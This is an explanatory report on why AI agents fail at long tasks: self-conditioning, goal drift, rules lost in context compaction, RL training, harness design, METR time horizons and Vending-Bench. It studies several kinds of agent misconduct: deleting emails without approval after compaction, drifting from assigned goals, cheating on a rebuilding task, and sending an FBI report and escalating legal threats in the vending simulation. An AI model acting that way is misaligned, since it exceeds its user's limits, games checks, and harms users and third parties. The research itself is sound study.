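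They first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% a turn. The models almost never failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had trouble keeping the total up to date while doing both.

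Accuracy also declined from turn to turn. The longer history might have caused this by itself, or the models might have been affected by seeing their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict text, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

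Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the most words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning managed no more than six. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

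Telling models to check their own work had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, but their checks used up the context window and their accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while rechecking, which is the harm that *f* measures in the formula above. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. This works for a running total because the latest figure contains everything the model needs, but it would not help an agent that had to remember in June why it changed a price in March.

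The experiment isolates one cause of failure, so its numbers don't carry over to real work. It also gave no credit for mistakes that a model later corrected. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in records of failed runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures in one test and 48% in another, but acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs were correct is subjective.

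### Drifting from the goal

Even an agent that carries out every step competently can gradually depart from its assigned goal during a long run, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated stock market, where each agent managed the portfolio of an invented investment fund. The agent's standing instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, it also received news of more profitable rivals and emails from investors who wanted higher returns, but no message told it to change its goal.

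To score drift, Arike and colleagues took the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run and subtracted the share in the test run. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all four drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents whose goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those meant to make a profit. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift.

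That reminder was not always enough in a harder version of the experiment, where agents first sought profit to build up the fund and then had to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always switched back, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were also more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

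Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long run of one repeated token, drift was much lower, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When they filled that phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that the agents were copying their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. The effect resembles self-conditioning, but involves a course of action instead of an arithmetic error.

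Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the goal was stated forcefully, all of them kept to it for 30 quarters under the same kind of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted from its goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with reasoning off, continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest version of the test in which the goal changed. The other models in that test often invested new money correctly but failed to sell the investments they had inherited.

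The result matters for roles because the owner of a shop run by an agent for a year would probably switch to a newer model at some point, which would inherit the record. Some harnesses also hand work from a cheap model to a stronger one when the work gets harder. But the experiment made the inherited record unusually bad and put more persistent pressure on the agents than most owners would. An inherited record had a different effect in a second setting, an emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first, so it is unclear how widely the findings apply.

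### What a summary leaves out

A shorter history would contain fewer of the agent's past mistakes, which might reduce both problems. Compaction shortens the history by summarizing it, but the summary can leave out instructions that still apply.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to review an email inbox and suggest messages to delete, but not to act until the user said so. Before its context was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted nothing without permission in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had left out the instruction to wait in 28 of those. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved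 deletions fell to 13, so the missing instruction does not explain every deletion.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations, tool-use sessions and research runs, then shortened these histories with various compaction methods. On average, the methods kept 17% of the instructions. They kept far more when the history was short, about 90% in one setting at 10,000 tokens. Most of the models were small or open, and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, so an instruction at the beginning was easy to mistake for part of an earlier conversation that was already over.

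Stronger models working on more realistic tasks lost less performance to compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models, while varying how often the harness compacted the history. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well however often this happened, and GPT-5.4 held up even after 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex was more fragile, and its score on reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction was most frequent.

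Repeated summarizing did more harm to the record of the task's rules than to the scores. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, which forbade copying the original program, submitting anything derived from it, and going online. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The losses accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one, so later summaries can't recover an omitted rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although Salle and colleagues had told the models to keep constraints. The missing rules did not cause the cheating that occurred, because it began before the first compaction.

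Salle and colleagues explain the difference by where the information is stored. An agent that forgets how much of a program it has written can check the files, but it can't recover a rule like "don't go online" that way, because the rule existed only in the conversation. They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries kept 81% of users' instructions overall. They lost 6% of the instructions on what to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

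A role would include many instructions of the kind that get lost. An agent could find what it had ordered in the shop's accounts and stock lists, but probably not the owner's request to hear about any customer complaint before the agent replied.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports a larger effect on the work itself. It starts from runs in which an agent finished a task, compacts the history partway through, and lets the agent continue. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the test, reached 68.5% accuracy, and the average was 56.7%. Agents that had lost information or lost track of their progress often repeated work until they used up their budget. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because an agent that finishes a task once will not always finish it again.

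*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that stay in the context but lose influence as it grows. A harness can prevent deletion by storing rules separately and adding them to every summary. Wang and colleagues built a component that does this, and it kept more than 90% of the instructions in all three settings. When the agent could then either obey or break an instruction, it obeyed at least 93% of the time. For rules that stay in the context but lose influence, the remedy is instead a model that gives them more weight or a harness that blocks the forbidden actions.

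### Learning from a distant result

Much of an agent's persistence comes from training. Language models now learn long tasks through reinforcement learning, the same general method that taught DQN to play Atari games. In a common form of it, the model attempts a task several times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

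Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage (its score minus the average) is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four attempts to write a program score 20, 40, 40 and 60. The average is 40, so the best attempt has an advantage of 20. If that attempt contained 700 actions, training reinforces all of them, including the 50 that the agent wasted on a broken command. The difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem. With enough attempts, the useful actions stand out because they appear more often in good runs, but longer tasks require more attempts.

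Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is scored only as a pass or a fail, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Every attempt in such a group has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from hours of computation.

Compaction adds to the difficulty. *RECAP* (2026) notes that the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries, so a single score at the end is a very noisy guide to whether that summary was good. Training can still improve summaries to some extent. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained an open model jointly on doing tasks and writing summaries. The trained model solved 66.4% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 percentage points more than the original model with compaction. The method was also used to train GLM-5.2,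 a much larger open model.

Chen and colleagues find that researchers commonly respond to these problems by scoring intermediate steps as well as the result. Step scores add a risk, because someone has to decide what counts as progress. If the same assumption shapes both training and testing, an agent may look better than it is.

All of this needs thousands of attempts and an easy way to score each one, which favours verifiable tasks. A program comes with tests that run in seconds or minutes, and a computer can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Developers can also restart either task from the same point as often as they like. A shop takes a year to produce a year's profit, which depends partly on the weather, and developers can't rerun the year with different prices. For a judgement task such as answering an upset customer, an informed person would have to read every attempt.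 Developers can use simulated shops or have another model do the grading, but the agent then learns whatever scores well in the simulation or with the grader. Agents will therefore probably become good at long coding tasks before they become good at tasks like running a shop, although some of the skill may carry over.

### Training a model for twelve-hour tasks

KLong, an open model with 106 billion parameters, shows how developers deal with tasks too long for ordinary training. Liu, Ma and colleagues trained it mainly to reproduce machine-learning research (*KLong*, 2026). The agent receives a paper and must implement its main contributions in code, without access to the original code. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and doesn't fit in the model's context window.

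1. Basic training: the model learns from examples of coding, mathematics, search and general knowledge.
2. Making tasks: one agent collects papers from major conferences. Another reads each paper and its official code, and writes a detailed marking scheme.
3. Copying a stronger model: Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces thousands of long attempts, and the researchers keep the good ones.
4. Splitting: the researchers cut each attempt into overlapping pieces that fit in the context window. Every piece begins with the task and the paper, so the model always learns with the original assignment in view.
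5. Practice with a growing time limit: the model makes its own attempts, and another model scores them against the marking scheme. The time limit starts short, at two hours for example, and rises from stage to stage.

The time limits ease the credit problem because the model gets a score sooner, and that score covers fewer actions. They might also teach the model to favour work that earns marks early, although Liu and colleagues intend the longer stages to help it handle longer tasks.

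Liu and colleagues measured how much the last two steps helped on PaperBench, a set of 20 such papers. With neither splitting nor practice, the model scored 38.63 out of 100 and stopped after about 115 turns and an hour and a half. Training on the split attempts raised its score to 55.92 and kept it working for about 733 turns. Much of that gain probably came from the model no longer stopping early. Practice with a growing time limit then raised the score to 62.59. Because they added the steps in order, the results don't show how well the practice would have worked without the splitting.

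KLong scored 11 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model almost ten times its size, but its teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored higher than both, at 69.75. KLong also improved on four other tests that it had not been trained for specifically. All four involve programming or other technical work on a computer, so they are not evidence that the training would help with tasks that require judgement.

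### Keeping the record outside the model

A better harness can extend an agent's reach without any training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles, each played by a model:

- The manager keeps the record of the task, which lists its requirements, the files produced so far and the facts discovered. It chooses the next subtask and writes down what would count as completing it. It has no access to the computer.
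- The executor carries out that one subtask. It starts with a fresh context, and the harness discards its working history afterwards.
- The auditor inspects the files, programs or screen to find out what really changed. It can look but not alter anything, and it doesn't see the executor's reasoning.

Suppose the task is to build a website with a working payment page. If the executor reports that the page is working, the manager does not mark it complete until the auditor has tried it and found evidence that it works. If the auditor finds that the page rejects valid cards, the manager writes a new subtask to fix it. The cycle ends when the audited record shows the original request has been met, when the agent gets stuck or runs out of rounds, or when it needs information or permission from a person.

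Each part of this design addresses a failure described above. A fresh context keeps the executor from copying its earlier mistakes. The separate record preserves requirements that a summary might omit. The auditor raises the share of errors that the agent catches, and it can't directly spoil correct work because it can't change anything. But in most of the experiments, all three roles used the same model, so the auditor could miss the same errors as the executor.

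Ma and colleagues compared the harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the same model in both. Switching from Claude Code to the harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine graphical programs with the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests long desktop work, the rate rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, so the agent still failed more than nine times in ten. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on part of that test rose from 20.0% to 34.3%.

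The design suits work with a definite end. Its manager derives the requirements from the original request, and its auditor needs criteria to check against. If the request were to run a shop at a profit, the manager would have to invent the criteria, and a careful audit would not make up for poorly chosen ones.

These comparisons introduce all three roles at once, so they don't show how much each contributes. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of a similar harness separately. The harness divides a request into subtasks, then checks the finished product against the original request and repairs any faults. They ran it with GLM-5.2 on 104 everyday assignments, such as researching a subject and preparing a slide deck.

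| Version of the harness | Average score (0 to 1) | Average time per task | Tasks with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subtasks nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 5 |

Removing either part from the full version lowered the score by less than two points, a difference that could be due to chance with only 104 tasks. Removing both lowered it by five points. The final check alone gave about two-thirds of the total gain and added only two minutes per task, so it was by far the more efficient of the two parts. All four versions kept the part of the harness that compresses the history and saves the results of earlier subtasks. Zheng and colleagues could not remove it because without it the agent overflowed its context window or lost track of its work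 and failed to finish.

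## Tests that time agents against skilled people

Tests like these each have their own tasks and marking scheme, so an employer can't tell from the scores how long a task an agent could take on. METR's time horizon puts agents on a single scale by comparing them with skilled people who were timed on the same tasks. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart of the results a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad review of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

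### How METR works out a time horizon

The method has six steps, which METR and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* both describe.

1. Choose the tasks: METR uses three sets, called HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA, the last of which contains the shortest tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program can score the result.
2. Time people: METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.
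3. Run the agent: METR chooses a harness, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. That makes about 1,000 runs.
4. Look for cheating: language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which the agent may have earned its score without doing the task as intended. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary.
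5. Fit a curve: a statistical procedure finds the S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that best relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
6. Read off the horizons: these are the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from making a task look much longer than it is.

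METR also requires a long task to be a single coherent piece of work. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks, ten at each of five lengths. The last column shows the success rate from the curve that best fits these results.

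| Human time | Tasks completed | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 1 of 10 | 8% |

The curve has the formula

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × log₂(*t*/*h*)))

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The term log₂(*t*/*h*) counts how many doublings separate the task from the horizon. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Here they are *h* = 64 minutes and *b* = 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

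An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. The 80% horizon is therefore the length at which

*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

which gives 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below 64 minutes, or about 13 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons depends on *b*, which METR estimates separately for each agent, whereas Ord's half-life model fixes the ratio at about a third.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, including tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes would get much more reliable work from it than the 50% figure suggests. Trying again would help with the tasks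 on which results were mixed, but probably not with those the agent always failed.

### From minutes to the end of the scale

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Both versions found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

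The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

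METR sometimes revises its estimates. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1, and in March it corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee's list puts it at 3 hours. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the larger set, the new values mostly fell within its earlier margins of error. It left out the other models for reasons such as age or lack of public access.

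The larger problem is that METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best agents. Most of the tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A test can measure an agent's limit only if it includes tasks that the agent usually fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones METR had. METR's 12-hour estimate of its time horizon therefore had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a researcher at METR, stressed to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

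A change to the worked example shows how such wide intervals arise. Suppose a stronger agent completes 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 of the ten tasks at each of the five lengths. It still completes more than half of the longest tasks, so the curve doesn't fall to 50% until a task length beyond them, about 26 hours. If the agent had completed one fewer of the longest tasks, the estimate would have been about 15 hours, and if it had completed one more, about 57 hours.

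The interval also makes it hard to tell how fast agents are improving. If GPT-5's horizon was exactly 3 hours, a horizon of 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later would mean a doubling time of eight months, and a horizon of 66 hours would mean one of about six weeks. A trend through many models is much more trustworthy than a comparison of the two latest.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some people now extrapolate from other tests instead. Naam explains that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index in a similar way to estimate that the strongest available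 models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates depend on the relationship between test scores and task length holding for models too strong for METR's tasks, which nobody can check without longer tasks.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which bases its account on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the updated time-horizon chart includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and shows some abilities still improving exponentially.

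Human times are also harder to obtain for longer tasks. One attempt at a 200-hour task would take a specialist five working weeks, and METR would learn little about the task's length if the specialist failed. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and if most of an agent's longest tasks were misjudged in the same direction, much of that error would carry over into its horizon.

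### How good are the human times?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no meaningful evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. One of his main complaints is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own staff's peers. Most of the people METR hired had indeed attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who did the software tasks had more experience than those who did the machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. With a slower group, METR would have recorded a longer time for every task and so calculated a longer horizon for every agent.

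METR thinks its human times are probably too long as a guide to ordinary work, because the people it hired were new to each task, while an employee already knows the company's code and remembers past conversations about it. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might need much less time.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler estimates how much these uncertainties matter. ErnestScribbler points out that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where few people attempted it or nobody finished. METR also ignores failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two of five people finish a task in three hours and the others give up after six, METR would record it as a three-hour task.

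ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons under different assumptions and found:

- Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.
- If all the human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then really be about 5 hours or about 28.
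- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more stable because an error that changes every task's human time by the same factor also changes every horizon by that factor. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, a measured increase from 4 hours to 8 would really be an increase from 2 hours to 4, which is still one doubling.

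An error that grew with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and the chart would understate how fast agents were improving. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. ErnestScribbler's analysis is a pseudonymous blog post with code written almost entirely by AI, so it deserves less confidence than a reviewed study. But it is hard to dispute its main point, that Witkin's criticism weakens the claim that an agent has a 12-hour horizon much more than the claim that horizons have grown quickly.

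Equal growth in time horizons may not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Outside that range, it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

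Lee's figures suggest that the rapid growth of recent years did not come from an easy stretch of the scale. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1, from 4 minutes to 40, fell within that stretch, but the faster increase from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 came after it. Unless the 12-hour estimate is badly wrong, agents improved faster where the tasks were getting harder for them.

### A 50% bar and mostly software

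In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts for the sake of argument that METR made its chart carefully, but objects to what people infer from it. The headline figure requires an agent to succeed only half the time, and he considers unreliability the central problem with this kind of AI. When some commentators said that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, he replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

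METR also publishes an 80% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, it was about 4 hours, according to Naam, compared with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

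If METR is right about that, reliability will improve with time. An 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon is two doublings behind, or eight months if horizons double every four months. In the worked example, the 99% horizon is about 19 seconds, between seven and eight doublings below the 50% horizon. At the same pace, that would be a lag of roughly two and a half years, though the curve is least trustworthy at such extremes. Even so, Marcus has a strong point about how far an employer can rely on today's agents.

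Marcus also objects that the chart covers only software tasks, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model can do most things people do in 16 hours. His example is watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at several other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The data for many of them was less detailed and less reliable than the data for software. METR found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed a great deal. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For example, if an agent had a 12-hour horizon in programming, a horizon a thousand times shorter at some other kind of work would be about 43 seconds.

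So a time horizon measured on software tasks gives some indication of whether an agent could build the shop's website, but none of whether it could negotiate with a supplier.

Marcus's last objection is that much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters, programs that check answers, and better harnesses, with the models themselves contributing less. This matters for predicting what larger models will do, but it matters less to an employer, who uses the model and the harness together. METR's method also measures them together.

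### Tidy tasks and judgement tasks

METR most fully concedes the objection that its tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin quotes METR's list of the differences. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much judgement it requires. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for mistakes.

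None of these conditions holds in the shop. The agent would deal with suppliers and rivals, have limited cash, and might permanently lose a customer through one careless reply that no program would flag.

METR defends its tidy tasks partly as fairer. If a task depended on past conversations or unwritten knowledge, neither the agent nor a hired professional could attempt it on equal terms with an employee who had them. But METR also found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set. In later work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A program can pass all its tests and still be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain. Naam's comparison with company data also fits the view that tidy tasks overstate what agents can do, since it found that agents could handle only much shorter tasks at the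 same level of reliability.

METR's tasks resemble the verifiable work that reinforcement learning improves most, which is another reason for caution. The same limitation applies to METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic, which relied on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

METR's November update includes tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the proposals and found none useful. Newsroom America reports that in another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

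The design task is closer to what people do in a job. A researcher planning an evaluation has to decide what is worth finding out, which existing tests already cover it, and whether the result would change anyone's mind. A model can write a complete, well-organised proposal for answering a question that nobody needs answered. The models did poorly, but how poorly depends on how often the same researchers would approve a colleague's proposal, since people discard many of their own ideas too. The result also depends on the taste of one organisation's staff, though they are presumably well placed to say what would help them.

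Scoring an argument requires a different kind of judgement, because the model has to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one but doesn't have to think of anything new. An agent running a long project needs this ability to assess its own plan, as does a model acting as the auditor in a harness. If models are weak at it, more checks by the same model will help less with judgement tasks than with code.

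Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how people evaluate AI, welcomed the move towards more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks from AI research cover few of the judgements people make at work, but they suggest that an agent's horizon on verifiable tasks does not reliably predict its judgement.

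### Why the clock can't measure a role

Despite these weaknesses, METR's method provides strong evidence that agents can finish some long tasks that people assign them. The agents attempt the same tasks as skilled people, with several runs at each, and reviewers look for cheating. An agent that reliably completes a tidy eight-hour programming task does work that would take a professional a full working day.

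These tests require only limited self-direction. An agent debugging a large program has to decide what to examine next and when to give up on an idea, so it chooses some of its own subgoals. But METR has already chosen the problem and defined success, and the agent's score depends only on meeting that definition. An agent that realised the program wasn't worth repairing would get no credit for saying so. Lee points out that people in real workplaces are sometimes unsure which task needs doing, and that their goals may change as they work.

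Making the tasks longer would not test whether an agent can decide what to do when nobody has asked for anything. A 1,000-hour task with a full specification would test memory, persistence and recovery from mistakes, which a job also requires, but whoever wrote the specification would still have chosen the goal.

A role also has no length that fits METR's scale. Much of it consists of short, repeated duties, and under METR's rule, 300 daily stock orders are a short task done 300 times. An agent with a half-hour horizon might manage them well. Handling the effects of earlier orders on later ones is harder, and METR's runs don't test this because each run is independent of the earlier ones.

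METR recognized this gap when it introduced the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, noted that the agents of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Few of an assistant's duties take an hour, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already complete programming tasks of nearly that length about half the time. An agent can therefore have a time horizon longer than most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job. Agents have improved enormously since then, so this example does not show whether they could do an assistant's job today.

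## Simulated businesses and sample jobs

A simulated business tests some of what METR's tasks leave out. The agent gets a role instead of a full specification, and its early decisions affect what it can do months later in the simulation, which runs in a few hours. The best-known test has an agent run a vending machine.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a 12-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. It couldn't handle the machine directly, so it sent instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human helper and could stock the slots, set prices and collect cash. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent could also skip to the next morning, when it received a list of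 sales and any new email.

A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using real information about each wholesaler. A formula determined how much customers bought. It started from a normal price and normal daily sales for each product, then adjusted sales for the agent's price, the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. For example, if a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% the agent adds to the price, it would sell seven at $2.40, which is 20% more. If each can costs the agent $1, the agent's daily profit is $10 at the lower price and $9.80 at the higher one. Backlund and Petersson kept every part of the job about this simple to test whether agents could keep doing easy tasks for a long time.

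A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the agent's final cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, averaged $2,218 over five runs. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, finished with $844. But Claude's lowest result was $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. The person played only once, so nobody knows how much human results would vary. The person said afterwards that they thought bankruptcy was very unlikely on any attempt.

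### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent tried to restock before a delivery had arrived. After each order, it received an email with the expected delivery date. On that date it told its helper to restock first thing in the morning, but the goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

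One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent instead announced that the business was closing, found that its account was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent daily legal threats, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second. An agent using o3-mini started typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Few agents recovered, but a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did after rereading an old email and noticing the date.

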